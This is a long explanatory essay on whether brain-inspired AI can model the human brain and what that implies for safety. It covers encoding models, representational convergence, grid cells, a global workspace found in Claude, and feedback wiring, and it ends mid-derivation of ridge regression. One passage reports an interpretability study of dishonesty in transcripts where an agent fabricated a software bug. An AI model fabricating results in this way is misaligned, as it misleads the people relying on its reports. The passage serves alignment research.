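# Whether brain-inspired AI could accurately model the human brain, and what that would mean for safety

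## What brain-inspired AI is, and what it would mean for it to model the brain

Brain-inspired AI takes its design principles, training data or wiring from the brain. Engineers have borrowed from neuroscience since the 1940s, mostly to make machines more capable, and some researchers now want to do so for safety as well. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) surveyed eight ways of doing this, from simulating the brain's sensory areas to training AI systems on brain recordings. They start from the observation that humans, the only agents known to have general intelligence, cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and can cooperate.

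How far that hope is justified depends partly on how closely an AI system could model a human brain, and "model" can mean several different things. A chatbot may answer a question as a person would. A program may predict how a patch of someone's visual cortex will respond to a photograph. A simulation may reproduce the wiring of an animal's brain neuron by neuron. Each of these models a brain in some sense, but a system that does one won't necessarily do the others.

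### Neurons, units and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, often thousands of them, through junctions called synapses. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. When their combined effect passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike, a voltage pulse that lasts about a millisecond, along its output fibre to other neurons. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron, and much of what an animal learns appears to be stored as changes in these strengths.

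A unit in an artificial network is a much simplified version of a neuron. It multiplies each input by a connection strength (a weight), adds the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. With that function, inputs of 1 and 3 and weights of 2 and −0.5 give a total of 0.5, which the unit outputs unchanged. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −1 and the output would be zero. The unit doesn't model a neuron's chemistry, and in most networks it doesn't produce spikes. A deep network has many layers of these units, and their weights are set by training on examples.

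Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that the basic problem in training is deciding whether to increase or decrease the strength of a connection. The usual solution is backpropagation. The program starts with random connection strengths, called weights, runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Modern systems repeat this over enormous numbers of examples.

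Brains seem to learn differently from modern AI. According to Science and Culture's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026), the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri and the psychologist James McClelland argue in their 2025 book *The Emergent Mind* that the brain cannot use modern AI's learning method, and that today's systems learn from roughly 100,000 times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They still regard human and machine intelligence as two versions of one phenomenon, because both store knowledge in connection strengths and both think, in some sense, in patterns of activity.

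A pattern of activity in a network or brain area is called a representation when it encodes an input. For example, a photograph of a spaniel might produce a list of several thousand numbers in some layer of a network. A photograph of a terrier might produce a similar list, and a photograph of a teapot a very different one.

### What neuroscientists record, and where

Most comparisons between networks and brains involve vision or language. To recognise objects, the brain relies on the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the head to the underside of the temporal lobe. Neurons early in the chain respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Neurons near its end respond to complex shapes, including faces, across many positions and sizes. The language areas are patches of the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left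 side in most people, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words.

The most direct way to record from these areas is with electrodes, fine probes that pick up voltage changes near their tips. They can register the spikes of single neurons to the millisecond, but implanting them requires surgery, so researchers use them mainly in monkeys and mice, and in people only when doctors already have a medical reason to operate, as with some epilepsy patients. Even a dense array of electrodes samples a tiny share of the neurons in an area.

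Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery, but it detects neural activity through blood, whereas electrodes measure voltage. Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in oxygen. Every second or two, it records one number for each voxel, a cube of tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. The blood signal peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire and takes even longer to fade. Someone listening to a story will hear about a dozen more words before the response to one word peaks, so the responses to all those words overlap. Researchers allow for the delay in their analysis, but the signal still combines the activity of many neurons over several seconds. A model could therefore match fMRI data even if its individual units behaved quite differently from the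 brain's neurons.

### Four things that go by the name

In its loosest sense, "brain-inspired" covers every artificial neural network, because they all descend from early models of neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a neuron could be treated as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, and that a network of these devices could carry out simple calculations, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. Two years later the mathematician John von Neumann outlined the architecture of the modern digital computer in a 49-page report that cited only their paper, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, says in Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain* that psychologists made key advances in neural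 networks while trying to understand the human mind.

In a narrower sense, the term covers systems that borrow a particular principle from the brain. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, were inspired by the visual cortex. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, resembles the unreliability of real synapses. Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, has long developed alongside research on animal learning. Other designers borrow spikes, or feedback connections that carry activity from later stages back to earlier ones. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador discussed spikes on a podcast from The Transmitter (2024) as a way to make AI models use less energy.

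Today's large language models are mainly loose descendants of brain-inspired designs. They run on the transformer, introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes how strongly each word in a text bears on each other word, and has little to do with what psychologists call attention. It multiplies one set of activities by another, which neurons could do only awkwardly, whereas most network operations multiply activities by stored weights. Transformers also lack the recurrent loops through which a brain carries its recent past forward. Instead, the program appends each new word to the input and works from the lengthened text, which serves as a working memory. Companies also train these models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the connection to the brain somewhat, but nobody designed the transformer to resemble cortex.

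Neuroscientists disagree about how much this matters. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that joins the two. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, finds the resemblance between modern AI and the brain "mostly conceptual". His analysis of citations suggests that neuroscience now gets tools from AI and contributes mostly classical concepts in return. The Transmitter ran a commentary in reply on the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers and the many design choices in current AI tools that parallel supposed properties of the brain. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), the magazine also interviewed David Sussillo,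 a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, about the divergence of the two fields. The caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still contribute to AI in the long term.

Terrence Sejnowski, who has worked toward both goals, told AIhub that people confuse understanding the brain with building things that work like it. Commercial developers of language models have mostly pursued neither goal. So if a language model matches the brain in some respect, the match probably comes from what the model learned, since its designers did not copy that feature from the brain.

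Some researchers do aim to match the brain, by fitting a network to brain recordings until it predicts how a brain, or one area of it, will respond to something new. The result is often called a digital twin. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) lists Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among the groups that released or began building large models of this kind for human or mouse brains in 2026, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. A related proposal is to take an ordinary AI system and train it further on brain recordings, in the hope that its representations will become more like human ones.

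The last kind of brain-inspired AI copies the brain's wiring. It starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them. Its most ambitious goal is whole-brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce what one particular brain does. Mineault and colleagues judged in 2024 that detailed biophysical simulation was probably many years away from solving everything at that level of detail, and that it was a very inefficient way to compute.

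### Levels of description and grades of match

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. For example, an abacus and a binary calculator can both be used to add 27 and 15, but the algorithms differ. The person at the abacus adds the units, 7 and 5, leaves 2 and carries 1 to the tens. The calculator converts the numbers to 11011 and 01111, adds them one binary place at a time and gets 101010, which it displays as 42. The implementations also differ, since the abacus uses beads on rods and the calculator uses transistors.

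The same algorithm can also run on very different material. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* reports that Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a tiny neural network inside the strategy game Age of Empires II. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. A brain-inspired system might therefore share the brain's algorithm without sharing any of its biology.

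It is less obvious which level matters for safety. Mineault and colleagues think no single level is likely to be enough. Detailed simulation is slow and a long way off, while modeling only the problem the brain solves, or only its algorithm, might leave out whatever detail makes human perception robust.

Marr's levels concern description. Testing a model against a brain needs something more concrete, and four kinds of evidence come up again and again, in rising order of how much they establish:

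- Same choices. Given the same inputs, the system and the person give the same answers.
- Same activity. A fitted function, called an encoding model, predicts recorded brain activity from the network's internal activity, on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Researchers report the result as a prediction score.
- Same representation. Inputs that produce similar patterns in the brain produce similar patterns in the network, and inputs that are far apart in one are far apart in the other.
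- Same mechanism. An intervention on part of the network, such as silencing some units, changes its behaviour in the way that the corresponding intervention changes the brain's.

The two adding machines match in some of these ways but not others. They always give the same answers, so someone who saw only those could not tell them apart. They even pass a generous test of activity, because a flexible enough function could work out the position of every bead from the calculator's binary digits. However, their representations differ. Going from 7 to 8 moves one bead on the abacus but changes all four binary digits in the calculator, from 0111 to 1000, so numbers that are close together on the abacus can be far apart in the calculator. Intervening on the machines shows that their mechanisms differ too. Clearing the eights place in the calculator's answer turns 42 into 34. The abacus has no eights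 place, and clearing one of its rods turns 42 into 40 or 2.

For example, researchers might silence a cluster of neurons that respond to faces in an animal's brain. If the animal then struggles to recognise faces but still recognises houses, silencing the matching units in a network with the same mechanism should have the same effect. A network that only gives the same labels might use the same units for both skills, so silencing them would impair both. This matters for safety because tests that compare choices cover a limited set of inputs. Outside that set, a shared mechanism is a much better reason to expect the network and the brain to agree than their past agreement.

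In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) say a good model of cognition should specify the computation, produce behaviour and neural activity that experiments can check, work from raw sensory input in natural settings, and show how its abilities arise through learning. They defend deep networks as the best available language for such models. Critics object that the networks differ strongly from biology, often behave in non-human ways and are too complex to give real insight.

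### The argument from resemblance to safety

The case for expecting safety from brain-like AI can be set out in four premises:

1. Brains compute.
2. Systems built on neural principles, or trained on problems similar to those the brain solves, can reach the same computation.
3. Researchers can verify that a system matches the brain.
4. A verified match makes a system easier to predict and to control.

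Even the opening premise has opponents. The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) brought together two neuroscientists, Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow, and the philosopher Luis Favela to debate whether "computation" is the right word for brain activity. Much depends on what "computation" means. If it requires a program that manipulates symbols in discrete steps, the brain probably does not compute, since its activity unfolds in continuous time. If it requires only that neurons turn inputs into outputs through internal states, in a lawful way that another physical system could reproduce, the premise is far easier to accept, and the argument needs only this weaker version. Someone who rejects even that could still find a simulated brain useful, as forecasters simulate storms without supposing that storms compute. But premise 2 could then no longer refer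 to the "same computation" and would have to be restated in terms of behaviour, activity and response to intervention.

Premise 2 also depends on what counts as a similar problem. In an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, which *The Transmitter* reported in November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate, among other things, whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body. If it does, a system trained only on text has faced a different problem from the one that shaped the brain, even if it writes like a human.

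Premise 3 faces a practical problem. Researchers can easily compare a network's choices with a person's, and with more effort they can compare network activity with brain activity. But to test for the strongest grade of match, they have to interfere with both the network and the brain. They can silence any unit in a network, but can rarely do the equivalent to a person. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most informative kind of match.

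Premise 4 combines a claim about understanding AI with a claim about controlling it, and one may be true without the other. Mineault and colleagues hope for "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with", and familiarity could well help people to predict a system. But a faithful copy of the brain may still be hard to understand. Engineers know every connection strength in ChatGPT, yet, as the essay on AI's divergence from the brain in The Transmitter points out, this has brought no immediate or deep understanding of how it works. Doerig and colleagues similarly argue that copying every molecular detail of a brain might explain it no better than one person's brain explains another's. Control is harder still, since people can often predict what a rival will do without being able to stop him. Mineault and colleagues also grant that humans wage war, favour their own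 group and fall for manipulation. They therefore recommend copying selected human traits, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, over reproducing a whole human mind.

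## Why networks trained on the same problems might come to work like brains

If a language model shares a brain's representations or mechanism, the match probably arose during training. The usual argument for expecting such a match is that a hard enough task has few good solutions, and that evolution, learning within a lifetime and the training of deep networks all search for them. A brain and a network that face the same hard task should therefore end up with similar solutions.

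Harder tasks tend to have fewer workable solutions. A program that only has to tell bananas from cucumbers can use colour, curvature or the shape of the ends, so two programmers could easily write programs with nothing in common. A program that has to recognise thousands of kinds of object, from any angle and in any light, has far fewer options, because almost every shortcut fails in some cases. Perhaps the only workable approach is to build up from edges to parts to whole shapes, as the ventral visual stream seems to do.

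This argument could fail in several ways. Even if a problem has few solutions, some of them may be very different from each other. A search may stop at a solution that is good enough, or favour a certain kind of solution because of how the search works. The brain and the network may not face the same task. The argument also leaves open how similar the two would be.

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have worked on that last question. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) gives the background. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguished phenomenal models, which only describe and predict, from explanatory models, which identify the parts, activities and organisation that produce a phenomenon. Craver and Kaplan later required an explanatory model to map onto the real mechanism. Read strictly, this requirement excludes nearly every deep network,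 because the networks' units don't correspond to particular neurons. In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed a looser requirement that lets a model leave out detail as long as its level of abstraction keeps the features that cause the phenomenon. They cite a deep convolutional network of the ventral visual stream as a model that meets it.

This helps the convergence argument a good deal, because the argument now requires only that the network's stages play the same causal roles as the brain's, not that training reproduces neurons. That is still a claim about mechanism, which correct answers alone can't establish.

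### Whether networks converge on one another

Researchers can examine every unit of a network, so much of the evidence on convergence compares networks with other networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) conjectures that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog, for example, both reflect the same world. According to the hypothesis, networks' representations of that world become more alike as the networks grow and train on more varied tasks.

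*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists two of the proposed explanations for why networks converge on similar representations. The multitask explanation, which is also the first premise of the convergence argument, is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. The simplicity explanation is that the standard training method tends to settle on structurally simple representations, which usually generalise well. If the demands of many tasks cause the convergence, a brain that meets similar demands should develop similar representations too. If the training method causes it, networks might converge on one another while brains, which seem to learn by other means, develop different representations.

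The convergence is also in dispute, because the scores that measure it have a flaw. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common scores rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks each turn 1,000 inputs into lists of *d* numbers that are all random noise. One popular score, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and should be near 0 here. In its usual form, it is about 0.09 when *d* is 100 and about 0.5 for wider networks where *d* is 1,000.

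Depth adds a second distortion. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks will tend to get a higher best score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They matched each input's representation in one network with that of a random input in the other, recomputed the score, and repeated this many times. A real score counted only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. Where the original study took the best score across many layers, the shuffled versions did the same. After this correction, most of the convergence in global structure disappeared. Inputs that were close together in one network still tended to be close together in the other, even when one network handled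 images and the other text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

A few months later, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputed part of this. It also calibrated its scores, but found that agreement in relational structure extends beyond neighbourhoods to the global arrangement, and generally strengthens as models get larger. It agreed that the match weakens considerably under stricter tests of distance, and neither paper found that networks converge fully on the same geometry.

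There is also a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity scores may partly reflect spurious correlation, and that the hypothesis needs some criterion for what a representation is about. If a pattern appears whenever a network sees a horse or a cow in the dark, it might represent horses, or it might represent horses-or-dim-cows. Even if two networks shared the pattern, their similarity score would not settle which it represents. The paper suggests studying how networks use their representations when they perform tasks, which is close to the intervention tests that a claim about mechanism needs anyway.

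Networks can agree with one another without agreeing with brains, because they share a training method and often much of their data.

### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Grid cells once looked like the best example of a network developing the same solution as the brain. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal walks around, and those places form a regular triangular lattice. Neuroscientists think the cells help an animal track its position from its speed and direction. In 2018, researchers reported that networks trained on this task had developed units with grid-like firing, although nobody had built the pattern in.

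Schaeffer and others (2022) trained networks to track position under a wide range of settings and found that the grid pattern depended on choices that had little to do with the task. The most important choice was how the network reported its position. A modeller can train it to output two coordinates, or the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire around one location. Under many of these settings, networks could learn to track position without developing grids. Grids appeared reliably when each simulated place cell had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression, and the width the modeller chose for this profile affected the spacing of the grid.

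Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on the theory of these networks, replied that their theory predicted this. A hexagonal pattern is the best solution with that kind of profile and units that cannot take negative values, and grids emerged when the theory predicted them and not otherwise. On this reading, the dependence on settings supports the theory.

The reply is a good defence of the theory, but it gives up the simple version of the first premise. Tracking position does not by itself make grid cells the only good solution. They may be the only good solution given a certain output code and a certain constraint on the units, but studying the networks can't show whether a rat's brain meets those conditions. Doerig and colleagues would regard this sort of repair as normal science, because they think a research programme may keep its core idea and revise the surrounding assumptions so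 long as the revisions lead to new predictions that experiments confirm. Astronomers, for example, kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet when an orbit didn't match their predictions.

### A workspace inside a language model

A newer candidate for convergence is the way thought is organised. Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, starts from the fact that most of what a brain does happens without awareness. Specialised circuits recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright, largely separately. According to the theory, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all these circuits at once. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

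Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the neuronal version of global workspace theory that they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, neurons with long fibres broadcast information across the brain. These neurons are denser in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the high-level areas of the temporal cortex, which handle information that earlier areas have already processed. The theory has two signatures, ignition and limited capacity. In ignition, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either abruptly amplifies itself and spreads or dies away. Limited capacity is why people absorbed in a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

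Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with reportability. For each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in its activity shifts what the model is likely to write, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

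*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the activity at layer *l*, *h*_final is the activity at the last layer, and *J*ₗ is a table of how strongly each part of *h*ₗ affects each part of *h*_final. For each word in the vocabulary, combining this table with the step that turns final activity into words gives a direction of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and they use the term J-space for the set of activity patterns that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

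They had selected these representations only because the model could report them, but the representations turned out to do more. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared there. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But it kept writing in Spanish, so routine prediction of the next word, unlike deliberate answers, had not gone through the J-space.

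In one of the tests that Dehaene and Naccache suggested from human psychology, the model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower but never named France. It was then asked either to name the country or to name a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name the country, but it failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. Suppressing an obvious answer is a well-known function of the human prefrontal cortex.

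Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the representations a model can report also guide its silent reasoning. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write out ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. On one set of transcripts, in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 ethics-related directions from the trained model's J-space raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, the same deletion reversed only part of the improvement.

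Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark and suggest that a workspace may be a "universal computational solution" on which biological and artificial systems converge. They know the theory very well, but they also have a stake in it. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents them as developers of the model that inspired much of the work, and they exchanged results with the team while writing their commentary.

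They also list what doesn't fit. The J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although later analyses suggest that these concepts amount to about six coherent ideas. All-or-nothing ignition has not been fully shown, although the later layers do settle quickly on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence. The J-space has no dedicated cells and shares its units with everything else the network represents. The network also lacks the self-sustaining activity seen in a resting brain. Gurnee and colleagues add that a language model has no obviously separate specialised processors for a workspace to connect.

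So the analogy is about function, and it holds in part at Marr's level of the algorithm but fails at the level of implementation. The evidence is much better than a similarity in choices, since the researchers intervened and got selective effects. However, they compared the network with a theory of the brain, not with a brain, and nobody can run the matching experiment of swapping a concept inside a person's head. If the theory is wrong about people, the network has matched only the theory. The finding also doesn't show that other facts about human thought apply to the network. For example, people can barely attend to two things at once, but that is no reason to think Claude has the same limit.

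Another problem with treating this as independent convergence is that language models train on text written by people, who mostly write down what they can report. A network that imitates such text may learn the organisation of reportable thought from it, even if the task could be done well without that organisation. Gurnee and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model can act only through words, so it is convenient for the network to share intermediate results in a wordlike form. They predict that models which also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. None of this bears directly on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), which sets out to reproduce a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the result does not demonstrate whether Claude has them.

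### Differences the argument has to survive

If the convergence argument is right, a difference in materials alone should have little effect on the solutions that brains and deep networks reach. A difference in the problems they solve weakens the case for similarity much more, because the argument applies only where the problem is shared.

Brains and artificial networks seem to learn by different rules. Backpropagation sends the output error back through the network using the exact strengths of the forward connections. A synapse seems to have only local information, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins, along with chemical signals that reach many synapses at once. Different learning rules could still produce the same algorithm for solving a problem. But if several algorithms would solve it, the learning rule can affect which one a network ends up with, and according to the simplicity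 explanation of convergence, the standard training method favors some solutions over others.

Spikes and dendrites are mainly details of implementation. If a unit's output represents a neuron's firing rate, the network leaves out only the precise timing of the spikes. But if the brain uses that timing to carry information, the omission affects the algorithm too. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, also compute, so one neuron may correspond to a small network of units. In that case units would not map one-to-one onto neurons, though a layer could still roughly match a brain area. Spikes also use energy. Huh and colleagues suggested that the brain's energy limits may push its representations away from those of networks, whereas *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that such limits could help convergence by favouring simple features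 that generalise.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, alter how strongly whole populations of neurons respond and how readily their synapses change. The same wiring can therefore work differently in a frightened animal and a drowsy one. This affects the algorithm, and it also affects the problem, because dopamine is involved in learning from reward and so helps determine what the animal pursues. Dehaene and Naccache point out that Claude has no counterpart to the brainstem systems that regulate vigilance. A network could match a rested person's choices but fail to predict what that person would do after two nights without sleep.

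Much of what a brain does is keep its body fed, upright and out of danger, and a network trained on text has no such task to lead it to work the same way. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no location in space and no signals of pleasure or pain, and that conversations do not change its long-term connections.

Suri and McClelland estimate that a model learns from far more text than a person encounters. This gap suggests more than inefficiency, because the number of examples affects which solutions work well. With enough examples, a network can do well by storing an enormous number of special cases. A child who has heard far less must rely on structure that evolution supplied or on other kinds of experience, such as seeing what happens when she drops a spoon. The network and the child might give the same answers to ordinary questions but different answers to strange ones.

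Feedback connections are harder to classify as a difference in implementation or in algorithm. The cortex has many, while a transformer has none between its layers. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that a one-way network can reproduce anything a looping network does, for as many steps as it has layers. A transformer can also write out an intermediate result and read it back. So the lack of feedback may be only a difference in implementation over short periods. Over longer periods it changes the algorithm, because a transformer can retrieve any earlier part of its text exactly, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.

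### What happens when a network gets feedback

Doerig and colleagues recommend testing such differences by building networks with and without a particular biological detail and comparing them. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for feedback in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration*.

The small networks had seven regions, four representing visual areas and three representing auditory areas. Each region received feedforward input, which drove its units in the usual way, and feedback input, which passed through a function whose output is never below 1. The network multiplied the feedforward signal by that output. For example, a feedforward signal of 0.4 with a feedback factor of 1.5 gives 0.6, but a signal of 0 stays 0 whatever the factor is. So feedback could amplify activity but not start or suppress it, which is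 roughly how feedback acts on many neurons in cortex.

The researchers then varied which connections were feedforward and which were feedback. For the brain-based version, they used the thickness and structure of the upper layers of cortex, measured in human tissue, to estimate how early each area comes in the hierarchy. This placed the visual areas below the auditory ones, so the visual areas sent feedforward signals to the auditory areas and received feedback from them. A reversed version swapped the two senses. In three other versions, the researchers chose the direction of each connection at random.

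All the networks had to classify images accompanied by sounds. Sometimes the image was ambiguous and the sound gave the answer, and sometimes the image was clear and the sound was misleading. The networks had to distinguish these cases. The researchers also ran the reverse task, with sounds to classify and images as clues, and trained every version from ten random starting points.

The brain-based network was biased towards vision. It was slower than the reversed network to use helpful sounds, and quick to ignore misleading ones. When an ambiguous image came with a sound from a different category, it tended to go with the image from the start of training, while the other networks had to learn to do so. When classifying sounds, only the brain-based network and one of the random ones learned to use the images. People show a similar preference for vision, so the network's choices match theirs,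 although only qualitatively.

In a second set of experiments, the feedback could also push a unit slightly towards firing, as real feedback sometimes does. The researchers added a comparison network whose connections between regions all ran forward, and it was about as accurate as the brain-based one. The two differed in their bias, which in the forward-only network varied with the task and the random start. When the networks had to switch between senses, the brain-based one was the fastest to learn to ignore distracting sounds but lagged behind the others at ignoring distracting images.

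One of the random networks performed consistently well even though its second visual region had become an auditory one. Tugsbayar and colleagues conclude that the tasks have several different solutions and that a network's wiring pushes it towards one or another. This is evidence against the first premise of the convergence argument, at least at this scale. A defender can reply that the tasks were too easy. The networks had only about 280,000 adjustable connections, and the stimuli were simple. That is a fair reply, but the defender needs to specify how hard the tasks must be before seeing whether the solutions agree. Otherwise any failure to converge could be blamed on easy tasks, and the premise could never be shown to be wrong.

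The study has other limits. The networks were trained by backpropagation, and the researchers did not compare their activity with recordings from brains. The idea that vision sends only feedforward signals to hearing is an extrapolation from the tissue data. eLife's editors and reviewers rated the evidence "solid" for the main claim, that feedback wiring creates lasting biases, but considered it only partial for a general framework that predicts behaviour.

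### Borrowing the brain's divisions

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that, if brains and networks converge, larger, more capable and better-trained models should resemble brains more closely, as should models that handle several kinds of input. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested some of these predictions in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, a preprint from September 2026, using seven models that process video, sound and text together. They varied the input for three of the models, and the activity of all three predicted fMRI responses better with every added kind of input. Across all seven, they found no reliable relation between how well a model predicted fMRI responses and how well it performed on benchmarks.

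Their more striking claim goes in the other direction, from brain to model. They added seven small modules, called experts, to a finished model, one for each of the seven large networks into which neuroscientists commonly divide the human cortex, such as the visual network and two attention networks. A gate sets how much each expert contributes to an answer. To specialise the experts, the researchers took brain recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*, cut the episodes into eight-second windows, and labelled each window with the cortical network that responded most strongly relative to its usual level. An AI system then wrote a multiple-choice question about each window, meant to draw on that network's abilities. Each expert trained only on the questions for its own network, out of 2,362 in total.

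In a second stage, the researchers froze part of each expert and trained the rest on half of the questions from each of five benchmarks, which test understanding of sound, music and video. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, by an average of 6.42 percentage points.

That figure is the gain over the unmodified model, so it includes the benefit of the extra modules and of training on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also tested experts of the same size that started from random settings and had the same second-stage training. The brain-based experts beat these by 3.26 points on average and were ahead in 14 of the 15 combinations. About half of the total gain therefore comes from the extra modules and the benchmark training rather than from the brain data.

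Even the other half may not come from how the questions were sorted. The random experts skipped the first stage, so they never practised on the 2,362 questions about *Friends*, and practice on audiovisual questions might help however they are sorted. Zhang and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of practice. They propose adding a control in which experts train on the same questions, sorted at random or by some other scheme.

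The labels give another reason for doubt. When the researchers split their four viewers into two halves and derived labels from each, the two sets matched on about 35% of windows, against 14% by chance. The labels from all four viewers matched on about 6%. So the labels carry some information about the brain, but they are a noisy guide to which network any one scene engages.

Some of the preprint's tests address the question more directly. On the *Friends* questions, sending each question to the expert for its labelled network gave accuracy 0.72 to 2.12 points higher than shifting the labels around, though for one of the three models the difference could easily be chance. Those networks had also trained on the questions they were tested on. On the public benchmarks, using the predicted brain response to choose experts added little in most cases. In one model, switching off the 98 internal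 features that best predicted cortical activity cut accuracy on one benchmark from 61.3% to 51.7%, far more than switching off comparable features did. In the other two models, the same operation had almost no more effect on accuracy than switching off comparable features.

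## How well deep networks predict brain activity

Zhang and colleagues needed a way to relate a model's internal activity to a brain scan before they could switch off the features that best predicted cortical activity. Neuroscientists usually do this with an encoding model, a fitted function that uses a network's activity to predict what a scanner or an electrode will record. Most of the evidence that deep networks and brains have similar activity comes from encoding models. Researchers calculate the accuracy of these predictions in several ways, which makes the scores easy to misread. A model that gets "nearly 100%" on one scale may get 0.3 on another.

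### Building an encoding model

Suppose a volunteer in a scanner looks at 1,000 photographs. The researchers run the same photographs through a deep network and save the activity of one layer in a table, *X*, with a row for each photograph and a column for each of the layer's 4,000 units. The brain recordings go into a second table, *Y*, with the same 1,000 rows and a column for each voxel. If the volunteer watches a film or listens to a story instead, each row is a moment in time, and the researchers shift the recordings by about five seconds to allow for the delay in the blood signal.

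They then set aside 200 of the photographs and use the other 800 to fit the model. They assume that each voxel's response is a weighted sum of the units' activity, or *Y* ≈ *XW*, where *W* is a table of weights with a column for each voxel. A voxel in a face area might get large weights on units that respond to eyes and hair, and weights near zero on most others.

The difficulty is that each voxel needs 4,000 weights and the researchers have only 800 photographs to find them with. Infinitely many sets of weights will fit those 800 responses perfectly, including the random noise in them, and most of these sets will do badly on new photographs. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It finds the *W* that makes this total as small as possible:

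‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors and the second adds up the squared weights. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The solution is

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

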